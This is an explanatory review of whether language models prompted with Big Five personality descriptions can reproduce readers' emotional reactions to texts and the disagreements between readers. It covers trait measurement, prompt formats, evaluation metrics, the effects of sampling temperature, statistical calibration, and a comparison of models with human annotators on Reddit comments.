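# Can language models given personality descriptions reproduce readers' emotional reactions to text and their disagreements?

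## Readers' emotions, personality traits and trait prompts

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer whatever a user types. Such models can write in the voice of many kinds of people, and researchers have begun to test them as substitutes for human readers. The researcher describes a person to the model, shows it a news story or an anecdote, and asks how that person would feel. A model used this way is a simulated reader. Judging its answers requires ratings from real readers, which are based on psychological research into emotion and personality.

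### Writer, text and reader

In *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) discuss the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". A reader's emotion is what a person feels on reading a text. Here, a supporter in Rome feels delight and a supporter in Paris feels disappointment. The writer's emotion is what the journalist felt, which may have been neutral. A third kind is the emotion a reader perceives in the text. Both supporters can agree that the headline is a flat report and still feel very differently about the result.

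The emotions people perceive in a text are a poor guide even to what its writer felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to upload their own posts, 729 in all, and to mark the emotions in them from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Strangers of the author's own age group, sex and race scored 0.32, where 1 means full agreement with the author, and strangers who differed on at least two of these traits scored 0.28. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better, but still not well, at 0.40. The experiment did not ask the strangers how the posts made them feel, so a good score on this task is not evidence that a model can simulate a reader's reaction.

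Some ratings called reader emotion are also guesses about other people. For EmoBank, a collection of about 10,000 English sentences, Buechel and Hahn asked raters what an average reader would feel rather than what they felt themselves, partly because this made untrustworthy raters easier to exclude. That wording hides much of the difference between readers in Rome and readers in Paris. In *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*, Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018) instead had 403 people rate their own state after each of five news stories. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, consider such self-ratings closer to the feeling itself than a third person's assessment.

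### How people report a feeling

The simplest method is to choose among named emotions. Many studies use psychologist Paul Ekman's six "basic emotions": anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. This list does not suit every text. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a paper on news headlines, mentions a poetry collection whose makers thought the usual set inadequate for art and added aesthetic emotions.

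Other studies ask for ratings on three scales: valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (how activated the person is) and dominance (how much in control the person is). Raters often pick from a row of small cartoon figures instead of numbers. Scales let a researcher say how far apart two reactions are, but they can miss differences between emotions. Donovan, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating the Relationships Between Basic Emotions and the Big Five Personality Traits* that anger and disgust both combine low valence with high arousal. Yet angry people tend to approach the cause, while disgusted people tend to avoid it.

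A single rating from one person is unreliable, so Buechel, Buffone and colleagues had readers rate their feelings on fourteen adjectives, each on a seven-point scale. They averaged six of the ratings (including warm, tender and moved) into a score for empathy, meaning compassion for the sufferer. They averaged the other eight, such as troubled and alarmed, into a score for distress, meaning the reader's own upset. The two scores had a correlation of 0.45, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Readers who felt more of one usually felt more of the other, but many felt mainly one.

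Another method is to ask people appraisal questions about an event before asking how they feel, such as whether they saw it coming, who is responsible for it, and whether they can do anything about it. In *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), participants described a recent event in their lives and answered 22 of these questions. They then rated positive and negative feeling separately and could choose several emotion names, since a real event often produces mixed feelings.

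The questions come from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion arises from how a person evaluates a situation. Richard Lazarus, an early proponent, distinguished judging whether anything is at stake from judging whether one can cope with it. Klaus Scherer later described a sequence of checks: whether the event is relevant, what it implies for one's goals, how well one can adjust to it, and whether it fits one's own and society's standards. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth found that six dimensions could distinguish fifteen emotions. In their figures, anger and guilt are both unpleasant (0.85 and 0.60) but differ widely in one's own responsibility for the event (−0.94 and 1.31). *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) reprints these figures and uses the theory to explain why "the tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed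 away" carry different emotions although both report a death. The same reasoning applies to the two football supporters, who knew the same fact but had opposite goals.

### The Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types

Personality traits are more lasting than a reader's goals, which change from one text to the next. Most experiments with simulated readers describe these traits using the Big Five model. *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* traces the model to research on the words that languages have for describing people and research on statistical patterns in questionnaire answers. The five traits are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (discipline and order), extraversion (sociability and enthusiasm), agreeableness (trust and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety, anger and low mood).

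A questionnaire measures each trait as a matter of degree. Donovan and colleagues used one with 100 statements, such as "I carry out my plans" for conscientiousness. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The researcher reverses the ratings for statements that indicate a low level of the trait, such as "I seldom feel blue" for neuroticism, then averages the twenty answers for each trait. Many studies of reading use a ten-statement version with two statements per trait. It saves time, but its scores are less precise, which makes any link between trait and reaction look weaker than it is.

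The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), popular in workplaces and online, sorts people into sixteen types, such as INFP, using four either-or preferences (extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving). People who answer almost alike can receive different letters if they fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, and the letters don't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. The MBTI also has no scale for neuroticism, a serious gap when studying emotion. Psychologists generally prefer the Big Five. In *Individual differences in emotional reactivity*, Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain that it covers broad traits and the narrower traits within them, that different informants largely agree about the same person, and that its scores predict outcomes in many areas of life.

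### How far traits shift reactions

Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of how the five traits relate to emotional responses. The most consistent findings were for neuroticism. People who scored higher on it felt negative emotions more often, reacted more strongly to stress and recovered more slowly. More extraverted people felt positive emotions more often. More agreeable people mostly reported less anger, but one experiment found that they reacted more strongly to sad material. The reviewers did not calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different things, and few of the studies involved reading.

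The experiment by Donovan and colleagues is more useful for judging the size of the effects, although it used film clips. In it, 203 people watched six clips, rated six emotions after each, and completed the 100-statement questionnaire. The table gives the correlations between each trait and a person's average reaction over the six clips. In a sample of this size, correlations between about -0.14 and 0.14 may well be due to chance.

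| Trait | Fear | Sadness | Disgust | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Openness | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Neuroticism accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between people's fear ratings (the explained variance, found by squaring the correlation). A viewer one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) more neurotic than average reported roughly 0.13 points more fear on a five-point scale. The clip mattered far more. Average fear was 3.94 after a scene from the horror film *Annabelle* and 1.13 after one from *When Harry Met Sally*. The effect of neuroticism on a single reaction is probably even smaller, because averaging over six clips removes some of the chance variation.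 Donovan and colleagues also tested many pairs of trait and emotion without correcting for chance findings, so no single correlation is secure until someone repeats the study.

Traits are much better at predicting how people feel in general than how they react to a particular text. Donovan and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which neuroticism correlated at 0.56 with negative feeling. Traits also predict other questionnaire answers well. *Associations between empathy and big five personality traits* found that the five traits together explained between 18 and 30 per cent of the variance in three scales of habitual empathy among Chinese medical students. Relying on such figures would lead us to overestimate how well personality predicts a reader's response to one news story.

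There is less evidence from reading itself, and it does not all agree. *Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022) studied about 75 American online workers who read news stories chosen because they tend to move people. More open, conscientious and agreeable readers reported more empathy, and extraverts reported less empathy and less distress. The paper reports only the direction of these links. It is also inconsistent about neuroticism, since the table links emotional stability, its opposite, to more empathy and less distress, but the discussion reports no discernible effect.

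De Hoog and Verboon (2020), in *Is the news making us unhappy?*, asked 63 people five times a day for ten days what news they had seen and how they felt. People felt worse when they perceived the news as negative. The personal relevance of the news changed the strength of this effect, but neuroticism and extraversion did not. With 63 people, a simple correlation must be at least about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a trait effect the size of the one in the film experiment. The result on relevance fits appraisal theory and resembles a finding from research on fiction. *Reading about minds* describes a study by Koopman in which readers who had personal experience with depression, which a Big Five score does not record, expressed more understanding for depressed patients after reading, whatever the genre of the text.

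### Trait prompts

A trait prompt is an instruction that gives a model a personality description before it answers. It belongs to the wider class of persona prompts, which may also state age, sex, politics or habits. The same invented reader, anxious and rather withdrawn, can appear in a trait prompt in at least three forms:

- As scores: "You are a person with these Big Five scores on a scale from 1 to 5: openness 3.7, conscientiousness 3.5, extraversion 2.4, agreeableness 4.0, neuroticism 4.2. Read the headline and rate how it makes you feel."
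- As adjectives: "You are tense, moody and easily worried. You are quiet in company and about as kind as most people. Read the headline and rate how it makes you feel."
- As questionnaire answers: "You rated how well some statements describe you, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). 'I seldom feel blue': 1. 'I often get lost in thought': 4. 'I carry out my plans': 3. Read the headline and rate how it makes you feel."

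Scores are compact, but a model needs information about typical scores to interpret them. Among the film viewers, a score of 4.0 would be about average for agreeableness, where the mean was 3.96, but above average for neuroticism, where it was 2.88. Adjectives are easier to act on but lose most of the degree, so a slightly anxious reader and a very anxious one may be described in the same words. Questionnaire answers stay closest to what the real person did, but they make the prompt long and leave the model to infer the trait. Sun and colleagues instead convert each person's demographic details and Big Five results into a short biographical profile.

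### The uses of simulated readers, and of disagreement

Simulating readers with a language model is appealing partly because it saves money. Sun and colleagues paid about £9,000 for 1,000 first-person accounts and 2,500 observers' annotations of them, and a model can produce the same number of ratings for much less. Researchers who train emotion classifiers would like models to replace some human annotators. A health agency could pretest a leaflet on simulated readers before printing it, a newsroom could look for the audience that a headline is likely to upset, and social scientists could study audiences that are hard to recruit. The agency and the newsroom would need to know which readers will react badly, as well as the average reaction.

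Annotation projects long treated such differences as a defect. They usually collect several ratings of each text and keep only the average or the majority choice. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues against the underlying assumption that each text has one true label and that annotators who choose another are mistaken. Annotators may differ because the matter is subjective or because more than one answer is plausible, and discarding that variation affects the data, the models trained on it and how those models are evaluated. She therefore lists public datasets that keep every individual rating.

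Some disagreement between raters is noise. Buechel and Hahn deleted about a tenth of their ratings because far too many raters had given the lowest value on all three scales, probably without reading the text. But carelessness cannot explain why readers in Rome and Paris react differently, and averaging their reactions gives a mild indifference that hardly any of them felt.

Suppose that 100 Italians and 100 French people rate the pleasantness of the World Cup headline from 1 to 5. A researcher with all 200 ratings can check whether a simulation matches the overall average, each person's rating, the gap between the two nationalities, and the variation within each. Italians' ratings will vary, for example, because some do not care about football. A model that answers 5 for every Italian and 1 for every French reader may get the overall average exactly right, but it exaggerates the gap between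 the groups and shows no variation within them.

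## How simulated readers are scored against real ones

Each of these four comparisons needs its own measure, as an invented example shows. Ten readers rate the valence of their reaction to a headline from 1 to 7. The five high in neuroticism answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the five low in neuroticism answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. A model given each reader's description answers 3 for everyone in the first group and 5 for everyone in the second. The last column shows a rule that answers 4 for everybody and needs no model.

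| | Real readers | Simulation | Always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Overall standard deviation | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups' means | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation, anxious group | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation, calm group | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance that the trait explains | 17% | 100% | undefined |
| Exact accuracy | – | 40% | 30% |
| Within-one accuracy | – | 80% | 90% |
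| Mean absolute error | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with real ratings | – | 0.41 | undefined |

A researcher who looked only at the first two rows would think the simulation excellent. In fact the gap between its groups is two and a half times too large, an error known as overshoot. Its readers also vary too little within each group, which is flattening. The two errors hide each other because the variance of all ten ratings (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts:

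total variance = variance between the group means + average variance within the groups

The variance among real readers is 0.96 = 0.16 + 0.80, where the trait explains the 0.16, or about 17 per cent of the total. In the simulation the variance is 1.00 = 1.00 + 0, so the trait explains all of it. Overshoot adds 0.84 to the variance and flattening removes 0.80, so the total barely changes.

### The average reaction

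To score the average reaction to one text, researchers subtract the real mean from the simulated mean, which gives 0.2 here. With many texts they can also correlate the two sets of means:

r = covariance of simulated and real means / (standard deviation of simulated means × standard deviation of real means)

Spearman's correlation uses ranks, where Pearson's uses the values themselves. Neither changes if every simulated mean is a point too high, so a high correlation does not show that the simulated means are close to the real ones.

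For some purposes, a model only needs to rank conditions correctly. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested models as stand-ins for people who use explanations of AI decisions. They compare such models to two badly adjusted thermometers, which can still put temperatures in the right order. A model ranks two conditions correctly if its errors on them differ by less than the real means do. Suppose real readers give two headlines average ratings of 3.8 and 3.3. A model that is 0.9 too high on the first and 0.6 too high on the second still ranks them correctly (4.7 and 3.9). A model that is exactly right on the first and 0.6 too high on the second ranks them wrongly (3.8 and 3.9), although its errors are smaller overall.

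### One reader's reaction

The measures for individuals compare the simulated rating s with the real rating h for each of n readers:

exact accuracy = number of readers with s = h / n

within-one accuracy = number of readers with |s − h| ≤ 1 / n

mean absolute error = sum of |s − h| / n

Exact accuracy treats a miss by one point the same as a miss by six. Within-one accuracy counts answers one point off as correct, but it is easy to score well on when most people answer near the middle. In *iNews*, a study of British readers' reactions to news posts, Hu and Collier (2025) warn that always guessing the average would probably do about as well on this measure as the models they tested. Among the ten readers, always answering 4 does better than the simulation.

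Mean absolute error takes into account the size of each miss. However, it is lowest for guesses in the middle of the ratings, so a simulation whose answers vary too little can score better than one whose answers vary realistically. A simulation that drew each answer at random from the real ratings of the right group would, on average, reproduce both the gap and the spread. Yet its expected error would be 0.96, compared with 0.8 for always answering 4. The same problem appears with real data in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, by Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), where the model with the lowest error on EmoBank gave answers that varied only about half as much as the human ones.

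Correlation across readers avoids that problem but does not detect overshoot. The simulation's 0.41 would be exactly the same if it had answered 3.4 and 4.2, the true group means, or 1 and 7. A stricter measure is the concordance coefficient, which Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, use to compare simulated and published effect sizes:

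concordance = 1 − mean squared error / V

V is the mean squared error expected if the simulated and real values kept their means and variances but were unrelated. Concordance falls when the simulated values have the wrong mean or spread. Answers of 1 and 7, for example, would score 0.24. But the simulation in the table scores 0.40, only slightly below its correlation, because its overall mean and spread happen to be nearly right. Its flaw is visible only when the simulated and real values are compared within and between the groups.

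### The spread of reactions

For ratings, the standard deviation within each group is the plainest measure of spread. Named emotions have no numerical order, so researchers use entropy, where p is the share of readers who give each answer:

H = − sum of p × log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when everybody agrees and rises as readers divide more evenly among more answers. It is 1.90 for the ten readers and 1.00 for the simulation. *Persona-E²* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) converts entropy to a consensus score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1.

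Entropy and standard deviation can rank the same sets of ratings differently. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) gives the ratings 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 as an example of high entropy and low standard deviation, since people differ often but only slightly. The ratings 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 have low entropy and a high standard deviation, because people split between two distant ratings. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answers people choose, so it is 0 both for a text that delights everybody and for one that disgusts everybody. Inoshita and colleagues therefore correlate human and model entropy over many texts, which tests whether the model's answers vary most where readers disagree most.

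Two other measures compare the whole distribution of simulated answers, q, with the real one, p. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, one first averages the two distributions into m:

JSD = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p / m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q / m)

The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. This suits named emotions, but on a rating scale it ignores how far apart the answers are. If all real readers answer 5, a simulation that always answers 4 gets the worst possible score, and so does one that always answers 1.

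The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, does take the order into account. It is the average number of scale points by which one would have to move the simulated answers to turn them into the real ones:

W = sum over k of |F(k) − G(k)|

F(k) is the share of real readers who answer k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the simulation. In the example above, W is 1 for the simulation that answers 4, and W is 4 for the one that answers 1.

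Pooling all readers can make simulated readers seem closer to real ones than they are on both measures. With the ten readers pooled, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.24 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.4. Within each group, they are 0.40 and 0.8.

### Differences between kinds of reader

With two groups and one scale, a researcher can compare the gaps, here 2.0 and 0.8. With many groups, it also matters which groups differ. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) construct three simulations of a population with three subgroups. All three match the pooled answers exactly, but the first gives every group the same answers, the second exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third assigns differences of the right size to the wrong groups.

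Their method tells these apart using Wasserstein distances. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each simulated group and its real counterpart, after dividing distances by the length of the scale. Adaptability starts from a ratio:

A = median distance between pairs of simulated groups / median distance between pairs of real groups

A ratio above 1 means that the simulated groups differ too much, and one below 1 means that they are too alike. For the ten readers it is 2.5. Structure is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, which measures whether the same pairs of groups are close or far apart in both. On four questions from the World Values Survey, da Silva and colleagues found a median accuracy of about 0.83 across 164 combinations of model, question and method, but a median structure of only 0.06. One weakness is that distances have no sign, so a simulation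 that swapped the anxious and calm readers' answers would score worse on accuracy but the same on adaptability and structure.

Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure for named emotions. They calculate how often readers with similar personalities choose the same emotion and subtract how often readers with different personalities do.

When many readers rate many texts, researchers usually estimate the influence of traits with a mixed-effects regression:

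rating = baseline + effect of the reader's traits + shift for the text + remainder

The trait effects are "fixed", meaning that the regression estimates one coefficient for each trait. The shifts are "random", meaning that it treats the texts as a sample from a larger population. If T, X and E are the variances of the trait effects, the text shifts and the remainder, then

marginal R² = T / (T + X + E)

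conditional R² = (T + X) / (T + X + E)

Marginal R² is the share of variance explained by traits alone, and conditional R² is the share explained by traits and texts together. Suppose the ten readers' pattern repeated over many headlines whose averages had a variance of 1.0. Marginal R² would then be 0.16 / 1.96, or about 8 per cent, and conditional R² would be about 59 per cent. The trait effect is unchanged, but its share of the variance has halved because the texts differ. Marginal R² values from a collection of similar texts and a varied one are therefore not directly comparable.

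Hu and Collier's 2024 paper indicates what R² values to expect. Across ten datasets of ratings for qualities such as toxicity and politeness, the text explained up to about 70 per cent of the variance, while known facts about the raters, mostly demographic, never explained more than 11 per cent. By contrast, similar facts plus attitudes and behaviour explained 72 per cent of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. When traits are correlated with age or sex, a single R² does not show which of them matters, but the *partR2* software (Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth, 2021) can divide it among the predictors.

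The regression above also assumes that a trait has the same effect on every text, although anxious and calm readers may react differently to a burglary but similarly to a football result. Researchers can let the effect vary by text, but the original formula for the random variance then no longer holds. *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* explains why and gives a more general formula.

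To test a simulation, researchers can run the same regression on real and simulated ratings. A larger marginal R² in the simulation does not prove that the language model exaggerates a trait's effect. If the model answered 3.9 for every anxious reader and 4.0 for every calm one, the trait would explain 100 per cent of the variance, even though the gap between the groups would be far too small. Researchers therefore need to report the gap between groups and the spread within them alongside R².

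### Baselines

A score means little unless we know how a simpler method would score. The simplest comparison is to guess the same answer every time. The best such guess is the median for mean absolute error, the mean for squared error and the most common answer for exact accuracy. Researchers should calculate it from readers who are not in the test set.

Running a model without a persona shows how well it predicts ratings from the text alone. Hu and Collier ran every model in their 2024 study both with and without a description of the rater. If the description improves the predictions, the traits in it may not be the reason. With descriptions, the answers of Llama-2-70b, a model from 2023, explained 40 per cent of the variance in toxicity ratings, up from 17 per cent. Yet the raters' characteristics accounted for only about 3 per cent of that variance, so most of the gain must have another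 cause. Perhaps the longer prompt helped the model follow the task. One way to check is to give the model a different reader's description. If the score stays the same, the model is not using the information about the reader.

Descriptions can also make models match people less well. Liu and colleagues tested ten models on twelve published psychology experiments and scored how far the models' responses supported the same conclusions as the human participants' responses. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.54 with no description and 0.48 with a detailed backstory.

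Researchers estimate how much traits can improve predictions by fitting a regression or a small language model to some of the real ratings and testing it on the rest. For the ten readers, a simulation that gives one answer per group does best by answering 3 for the anxious group and 4 for the calm one. Its mean absolute error is then 0.7, only 0.1 lower than if it always answered 4.

Hu and Collier tried this with questions from an American election survey. The best large models captured up to 81 per cent of the variance that a linear regression could explain from the same personal details. But where the regression explained less than 10 per cent of the variance, the models often captured almost none of it. For reactions to texts, personal details usually explain less than 10 per cent.

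### The human reference

Real readers are not perfectly predictable either, so researchers also measure how well people predict one another. They can compare one reader with the others, or the average of half the readers with the average of the other half. Two of the ten readers, picked at random, differ by 1.2 points on average, which is a larger error than the simulation's 0.8 and also larger than the error from always answering 4. Predicting a reader better than another reader does is therefore a low standard for a single guess. A simulation meant to match a group's average should be judged against how well one half of the group matches the other.

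When a model simulates an individual reader, the best reference is that person's answers to the same questions at a later date. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and the researchers divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency. If a reader repeats 80 per cent of her answers and the model matches 68 per cent of her answers, the model scores 0.85. This separates the model's failures from changes in the reader's mood or attention. Few collections of reader emotions allow this calculation, because most record each reaction only once.

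### Enough readers and enough texts

The human results also have sampling error. With five readers per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap of 0.8 runs from about −0.7 to 2.3. This includes both zero and the simulation's 2.0, so ten readers are too few to show that the simulation overstates the gap. With 100 readers per group and the same spread, the interval would be about 0.5 to 1.1, which would exclude 2.0 and show that it does. Estimating entropy also takes many readers, because five people can give at most five different answers and small samples usually underestimate it.

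The readers also need to respond to the same texts. In many studies of appraisal, each person recalls and rates an event from their own life. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) argues that comparing a model with people on such data is unfair, because one model rates all the events while a different person rates each one. The researchers instead wrote scenarios and had several people rate each one. The number of readers per text varies greatly between datasets, from about five in *iNews* to 36 in *Persona-E²*.

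To compare two prompts, researchers should run both on the same readers and texts and analyse the differences, since this removes the variation that both runs share. Inoshita and colleagues use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences lean consistently in one direction. Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the difference for each.

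The safest way to resample is to draw whole readers and whole texts. Fifty ratings from one reader are not fifty independent pieces of evidence about readers, and ratings of the same text are all affected by that text's peculiarities. Kenny and colleagues draw 10,000 samples from the models' responses but keep the human ranking fixed. Their intervals show how stable the models' answers are, but not whether another group of people would have produced the same ranking.

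### Why a higher temperature does not add readers

A model that gives the same answer every time seems to need more randomness. When it answers on a scale, it assigns a probability to each option and the program draws one of them. A setting called temperature, T, changes these probabilities:

new probability of an option ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

Raising a model's sampling temperature above 1 makes its options more equally likely, while lowering it below 1 makes the most likely option even more likely. Ten answers drawn at a high temperature may not be equivalent to answers from ten readers.

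Kenny and colleagues explain the mistake by dividing the variation in people's responses into randomness within each person, who might answer differently on another day, and lasting differences between people. Drawing repeatedly from one model with one prompt measures how much the model's output varies, but doesn't show that the model reproduces the differences between people. An anxious reader also tends to react anxiously to the next text, whereas the seventh draw for one headline has no connection with the seventh draw for another, so the two can't be treated as the same reader's responses.

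Raising a model's sampling temperature makes its answers more varied, but the variation poorly matches where people disagree. Inoshita and colleagues sampled four models at four temperatures, though they do not regard the samples as a simulation of human disagreement. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from human labels fell slightly, for example from 0.62 to 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5. At the highest temperature, the correlation between human and model entropy was still only about 0.2 for all four models.

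Changing the temperature has little effect when a model puts nearly all the probability on one option. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), which concerns how people interpret "only" and "even", the model gave the top rating in every trial with "only" at a temperature of 1. The researchers also drew 20 answers at each of several temperatures from 0 to 2 for a subset of items, and the answers remained highly stable.

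Raising the temperature, where it does have an effect, can distort the average rating. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that on an ordered scale a higher temperature pulls the expected answer towards the middle. Suppose a model reading a tragic story puts a probability of 0.90 on a valence of 1 and divides the rest equally among 2 to 7. Raising the temperature to 2 moves the expected rating from 1.35 to 2.57, so the simulated readers' ratings vary more but are also much less negative.

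Raising the temperature can also distort the relations between a person's answers. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), raising it above the default moved all three models tested further from the human correlations between scores on one questionnaire and scores on another.

### When simulations count as evidence about people

Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher may use a simulation in place of people on new texts once it has passed these tests on one set. They call this approach "heuristic" validation because it relies on the hope that agreement in one setting will carry over to another. They accept it for exploratory work, such as choosing which of twenty leaflets to test on real readers, but not for confirming a claim about people. In one replication of 156 experiments that they review, models reproduced up to 81 per cent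 of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and others, give two conditions for replacing people outright with a model. One is that the model's training data must not have included the test material. Otherwise the model may do well on familiar texts and worse on new ones. This is a concern for public collections such as EmoBank, whose texts and ratings anyone can download. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers need texts written after training ended or a model with documented data. Of 53 studies in a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one compared models with people on new scenarios.

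The other condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Even small errors can distort it if they depend on the reader's traits. In the ten-reader example, the simulated ratings are on average 0.4 too low for the anxious group and 0.8 too high for the calm group. The overall error is only 0.2, but the simulation overstates the gap between the groups by 1.2, the difference between the two errors. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, yet a regression that used them was off by about 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

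It is hard to establish this second condition without collecting the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend statistical calibration, which combines a small sample of people with a large number of simulated answers. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as follows:

estimate = real mean − λ × (simulated mean for the same people − simulated mean for the additional people)

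Suppose 100 real readers give a leaflet an average valence of 3.8. The model's answers for those 100 readers average 4.0, and its answers for 10,000 other descriptions from the same population average 4.1. The difference of 0.1 suggests that the 100 readers reacted slightly more negatively than the population would. Setting λ = 1 adds the full difference to the real average, raising the estimate to 3.9. The model's tendency to answer too high cancels out because it affects both of the model's averages. Researchers set λ according to how well the model predicts real answers. If the model is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the real average.

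Simulated responses have so far only modestly reduced the need for human ones. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 real ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 more real decisions. Hullman and colleagues attribute this partly to the models and partly to people, whose answers to the same question vary. They also note that many human experiments are small and noisy, so a mismatch with a single published result does not always mean the model is wrong.

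Calibration corrects averages and regression coefficients, but it does not make predictions for individuals accurate. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) obtained unbiased population estimates in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, but individual answers remained hard to predict. The model cannot distinguish people with the same demographic profile, even when they respond differently.

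## Models without a personality description: Reddit comments and literary excerpts

To judge what a trait prompt adds, researchers need to know how the same model answers without one. Two studies from 2026 provide that comparison by testing models that received no description of a reader. Inoshita and colleagues compared four small or inexpensive models with human annotators on 2,000 Reddit comments and 2,000 EmoBank sentences. In *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues compared three larger models with people who rated their own feelings while reading literary excerpts.

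### The writer's emotion or the reader's

The Reddit comments come from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of about 58,000 comments that 82 annotators labelled with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". The annotators, all native English speakers from India, had to identify the emotions the writer expressed, not their own. They read each comment without the discussion around it. Three annotators labelled each comment, and two more labelled it if no two of the first three chose the same emotion.

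EmoBank comes closer to measuring reader emotion, but its raters guessed how an average reader would feel, whereas Inoshita and colleagues told the models to rate how the text "makes you feel as a reader". EmoBank also has a separate set of ratings for the writer's emotion, and Inoshita and colleagues do not say which set they used.

Their study therefore tests whether a model's answers vary on the same texts as people's do, without comparing models with what readers felt. A simulated audience would have to pass this test too.

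### How far the models' labels differ from people's

Inoshita and colleagues collected 40 answers from each model for every text, ten at each of four temperatures, for a total of 640,000. For each Reddit comment, they compared the distribution of a model's labels with that of the annotators' labels. They chose 500 comments on which all annotators agreed, 1,000 on which annotators partly agreed, and 500 on which no two annotators shared a label. The first and last groups each make up 25 per cent of this sample, but about 14 and 6 per cent of the full collection.

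For comparison, the researchers included RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, trained on GoEmotions labels. The table shows each model's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators (from 0, identical, to 1) and the correlation between human and model entropy.

| Model | Divergence, all comments | Annotators all agree | No two agree | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | 0.47 |
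| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

The four general models differ from the annotators one and a half to two times as much as RoBERTa does. Their answers vary only slightly more on comments that divide people than on comments that do not. Most surprisingly, the models still score between 0.31 and 0.56 on comments where the annotators were unanimous.

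The instructions may partly explain this. Demszky and colleagues let annotators choose several emotions, but only those they were reasonably confident about, and told them to choose "neutral" if they were not certain of any. As a result, 83 per cent of the comments carry a single label. The models, however, were told to select all emotions that apply. On a comment that everybody labels "anger", a model that always answers "anger" and "annoyance" has a divergence of 0.31. If it always adds "disapproval", the divergence is 0.46, about the same as GPT-5.4-mini's score on unanimous comments.

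The models' label rates fit this explanation. Across all 28 categories, GPT-5.4-mini assigns about 0.6 more labels per comment than the annotators do on average, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 0.8 more and Llama 3.1 8B about 1.0 more. Qwen3-8B, which has the smallest divergence, assigns only 0.1 more. A prompt that repeated the annotators' instructions word for word might have narrowed the gap considerably.

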